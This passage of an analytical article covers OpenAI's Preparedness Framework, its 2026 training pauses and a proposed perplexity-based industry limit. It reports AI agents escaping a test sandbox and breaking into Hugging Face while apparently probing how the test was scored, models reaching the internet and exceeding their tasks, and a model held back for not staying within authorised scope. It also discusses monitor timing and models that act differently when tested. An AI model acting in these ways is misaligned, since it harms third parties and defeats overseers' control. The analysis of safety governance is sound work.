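In November 2025, OpenAI still treated a slowdown as an open question. Das reported that the company wanted safety research to inform global decisions, such as whether to slow development while researchers studied systems capable of recursive self-improvement.

### The Preparedness Framework

The Preparedness Framework is the closest OpenAI has come to a public standard for halting its own work. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023 and a revision in April 2025.

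| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomous models | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | Risk is Medium or lower after safeguards | A model at High or above has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
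| Condition for further development | Risk is High or lower after safeguards | A model at Critical has such safeguards during development as well |
| If a rival releases a dangerous system | No special rule | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |

In the 2025 version, a model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、新モデル「Astra」の開発を一部停止 「重大」水準のサイバー攻撃能力の可能性* (2026) explains that a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop working attacks without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI must halt development of a Critical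 model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

A group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's commercial success, then decides or appoints someone to decide. The board's Safety and Security Committee can overrule that decision.

The 2025 revision drew criticism. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that the chief executive could approve the release of very dangerous capabilities. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular use. Others objected to dropping persuasion from the framework. OpenAI replied that it would deal with persuasion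 through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its models for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

The revision's most disputed clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI reasons that withholding a capability prevents little harm once anyone can get it elsewhere. That is sometimes true, but a second unsafe system can reach more people and may fail in different ways. If every lab had such a clause, they could all loosen their rules after a single release without adequate safeguards.

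Accounts also differ on who now does this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI denied this. It said that separate research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, according to *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (ETV Bharat, 2026). Both accounts could be partly right if OpenAI kept the work but split up the central team.

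### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks when some of them left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report dated the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

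OpenAI's monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped. Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Such underestimates are a serious problem for any rule that depends on a capability rating. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical, so the Framework's strictest rules for development did not apply to the models involved. Those models still caused the year's most serious known incident, before they were released.

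### The pauses of August

OpenAI first responded by stopping its frontier models from doing research work in which they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then restored code execution under tighter restrictions and reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its new model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI paused only the internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Jeffrey Ladish, executive director of the research group Palisade Research, thought the company should have paused Astra sooner, according to Techlusive's *Why OpenAI paused work on Astra AI model after internal cybersecurity tests* (2026).

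OpenAI disclosed its broadest slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which gave both the attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for caution. For two weeks, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (RL), the stage in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned frontier RL run remained on hold while it trained smaller models and tested its safeguards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that a significant number of other Astra projects were also waiting for secure environments.

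During the pause, OpenAI expanded its monitoring. Classifiers now examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which review the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a likely serious violation is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could still have an hour to act. The model that posted its test results to GitHub earlier in the year took about an hour to find a way out of its sandbox.

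The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute that the monitored models use. That is 20 of every 120 units, or a sixth of the total, which is substantial but less than the "fifth of the machine" that Constantin describes. The estimate covers only the activity that OpenAI monitors.

Altman wrote that OpenAI had "always said" it would act if capabilities outstripped safety and alignment, but its earlier promises were less direct. In 2023, it promised to change its deployment plans significantly if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, and the Framework required it to stop development only of models it had rated Critical. The August pause went further and also covered models without that rating.

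### Astra's release

OpenAI restarted its largest RL run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited group of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cybersecurity abilities.

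Both versions of the Framework allow OpenAI to release a model rated Critical if safeguards reduce the risk enough. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI would have had to show that Astra's remaining risk was Medium or lower. Under the 2025 version, it had to judge the safeguards sufficient, which leaves more room for argument. OpenAI also developed the stricter controls while it was deciding whether Astra met them. OpenAI may have judged correctly, but the rule gave outsiders no fixed standard for checking its judgment.

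OpenAI had by then begun rewriting the Framework, and Constantin reported its view that the document no longer fits the systems it is building.

### September's pause and the shelved model

On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause became public around 25 September. According to The Insider, a Russian news outlet, the pause came shortly after news that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their tasks while collecting data from US government websites and had found developers' access keys on the Education Department's site.

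OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. OpenAI announced this on 23 October, 22 days after the restart.

Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the internet and found ways to communicate with agents that should have been isolated. OpenAI fixed the flaws they used, cut off internet access and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, so the exercise also helped people outside the company.

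OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A more capable or more patient agent might still find one. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The main pauses compare as follows:

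| When | What prompted it | What stopped | What came before the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| From late July | Attack on Hugging Face | Research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | Safer environments and a review of each kind of work |
| From 7 August | Astra's possible Critical rating | Astra work that did not meet new security rules | A move to secure environments |
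| Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August | The attack and Astra's abilities | RL training of the latest models meant for deployment | Stronger security and more monitoring |
| Until 28 August | The same | The largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and tests of safeguards |
| 20 September to 1 October | A research model's internet access | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Break-out tests and repairs |

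OpenAI also held back a finished model. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the company had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the delay affected only one version. Still, this is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes withhold a product because of how it behaves. The Framework has no High or Critical threshold for staying within authorised limits, so the decision seems to have rested on a broader judgment.

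OpenAI has therefore shown that it will stop work even when stopping puts it at some disadvantage. But in July and September it stopped only after its models had got out. The Astra pause of 7 August was the only one that began with a capability test. OpenAI decided when to end each pause and didn't need any outside body to agree.

### The proposal of November 2026

In the essay that OpenAI published on 22 November, Pachocki proposed an industry standard under which developers would promise not to cross a first limit until they had achieved something concrete, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Further limits would work the same way. He also wanted developers to agree on how to test advanced models, and how to challenge one another's safety arguments, before anyone used those models.

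Altman and Brockman extended the idea on 30 November. Their first principle is to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, since even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Their second principle would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

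For the first threshold, they wanted the test to focus on monitorability, which has declined as models have improved. In his post on X, quoted by NDTV Profit, Altman separated this near-term problem from the longer-term question of how much smarter than people AI should become. He left that question to society and said "the details will matter a lot".

Under most earlier safety rules, including the Preparedness Framework, a lab looks for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Pachocki expects models to develop new abilities that nobody is testing for, so he wants a general measure that could stop a lab before it discovers what its next model can do.

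### How perplexity works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Researchers calculate perplexity by checking how much probability the model gave to the tokens that really came next, in text it did not see during training. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the formula is:

perplexity = exp( −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N* )

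Suppose a model reads three tokens and gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39, so the perplexity is exp(1.39), or 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. That is the average before the last step, also called the cross-entropy loss, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* explains. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, its figures can be turned back into the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gives to the right token:

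| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 50% to 51% |

The changes look small compared with the difference in what the models can do. Predicting the next line of a proof or program sometimes requires inferring what its author was doing, so a small average gain can reflect a large gain on the hardest tokens. Pachocki recalled that OpenAI had given its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before the model at 0.76 began to answer them one after another. He thought a similar burst of progress could come in research on pretraining, the first stage of training, as soon as 2027.

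OpenAI's scores improved steeply in 2026. Pachocki attributed this mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and less to AI doing the research.

### Would a perplexity limit work?

One difficulty is that labs split text into tokens differently, so their losses per token aren't directly comparable. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 80. If one lab's tokeniser divides the passage into 100 tokens, its model scores 0.80. If the other lab's tokeniser divides it into 120, its model scores 0.67, which looks like a major advance. Labs could avoid this by dividing the loss by the length of the text in bytes, a fixed unit of computer storage, as Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, has suggested.

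The choice of test text also affects the results. Pachocki's figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so they measure how well a model predicts what OpenAI's programmers write. A lab whose models write better prose than code might look less advanced than it is. Microsoft has shown that a comparison is still possible. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code with the same tokeniser and reported 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Mowshowitz. But OpenAI can't publish the code, because labs could then train on it and spoil the test.

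A more serious weakness is that perplexity mainly measures pretraining and misses much of what developers add afterwards. Pachocki acknowledged that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity despite being almost three years apart. A 2023 agreement to stop at about GPT-4's level would have done little to prevent reasoning models as capable as GPT-5.2, although it would have ruled out OpenAI's newest models, whose perplexity is much lower. Pachocki and OpenAI propose using other measurements alongside perplexity, and any workable limit would depend heavily on them.

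OpenAI specifically mentions RL and the use of models in its accounts of its August and September pauses, and perplexity largely doesn't measure either. A perplexity limit would mostly restrain pretraining. The proposal would therefore add a restriction, but might not have stopped the work that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Equal drops in the score also don't represent equal improvements. No model can predict text perfectly, because people could always have written something else, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If it were 0.60, moving from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable error, while an equal drop from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half. Labs that set thresholds at equal intervals might therefore allow larger and larger gains in ability between them.

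Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, is a particularly poor basis for a limit "relative to people". In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found that people did worse at this task than even fairly small language models. By that measure, AI passed human ability years ago. Labs would need a different test to measure how far a system exceeds people at planning, persuasion or research.

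Some critics doubt that the score explains the abilities at all. Mowshowitz accepted that mathematical ability improved as perplexity fell, but pointed out that many other things improved at the same time. He also reported the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be an artefact of measurement. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. This matters less here because a model can be dangerous even if it is often wrong.

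Supporters can answer that an imperfect measure is better than compute alone. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, called perplexity a much better basis for pacing because AI seems to be speeding up research largely by using compute better. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, considered perplexity a natural metric for many kinds of limits and urged other companies to publish theirs.

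### No number and no enforcer

Neither November text contains a first limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, added that Altman and Brockman did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. The milestone for monitorability is also unspecified. A standard might, for example, require monitors to catch 99 of every 100 serious violations planted by testers, but passing would mean little if the model could recognise the planted cases and behave differently at other times. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when someone is testing them.

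Even if the limit were a specific number, compliance would be hard to verify. Companies usually want their models to score well, but a lab approaching the limit would benefit from looking less advanced. It could test on harder text, report an older version of the model, or stop pretraining just short of the limit and put its effort into RL. An outside evaluator using its own secret test text could prevent some of this, but only if every lab gave it access to unreleased base models. Without an international agency like the one OpenAI proposed in 2023, the rules would depend on voluntary access or national law.

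OpenAI replies that labs need common standards because a company that is cautious alone puts itself at a disadvantage. On 30 November, OpenAI wrote that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable rules. Customers can switch to a competitor's newer model, and researchers may leave for a lab that is still training. If every lab had to stop at the same point, none would fall behind the others by stopping.

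This argument supports shared standards more strongly than it supports waiting until they exist. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, and the company still released a new flagship in November. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, also without a common limit. Leading labs can evidently manage short pauses, but one company would find it much harder to sustain a year-long pause, which a real failure of monitoring might require.

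*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman has also said no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. The Preparedness Framework has a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements after a rival's release, which is hard to reconcile with that principle. OpenAI could remove the clause when it rewrites the framework, without anyone else's agreement. It could also name the perplexity score at which it would stop on its own, even if it hoped others would later adopt the same one.

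By late November, Microsoft was the only other large developer known to have published a comparable score. Anthropic has said it prefers tests of particular capabilities, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not named a specific alternative. He thought American securities law might also prevent Anthropic from publishing its perplexity scores before 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock market listing ends.
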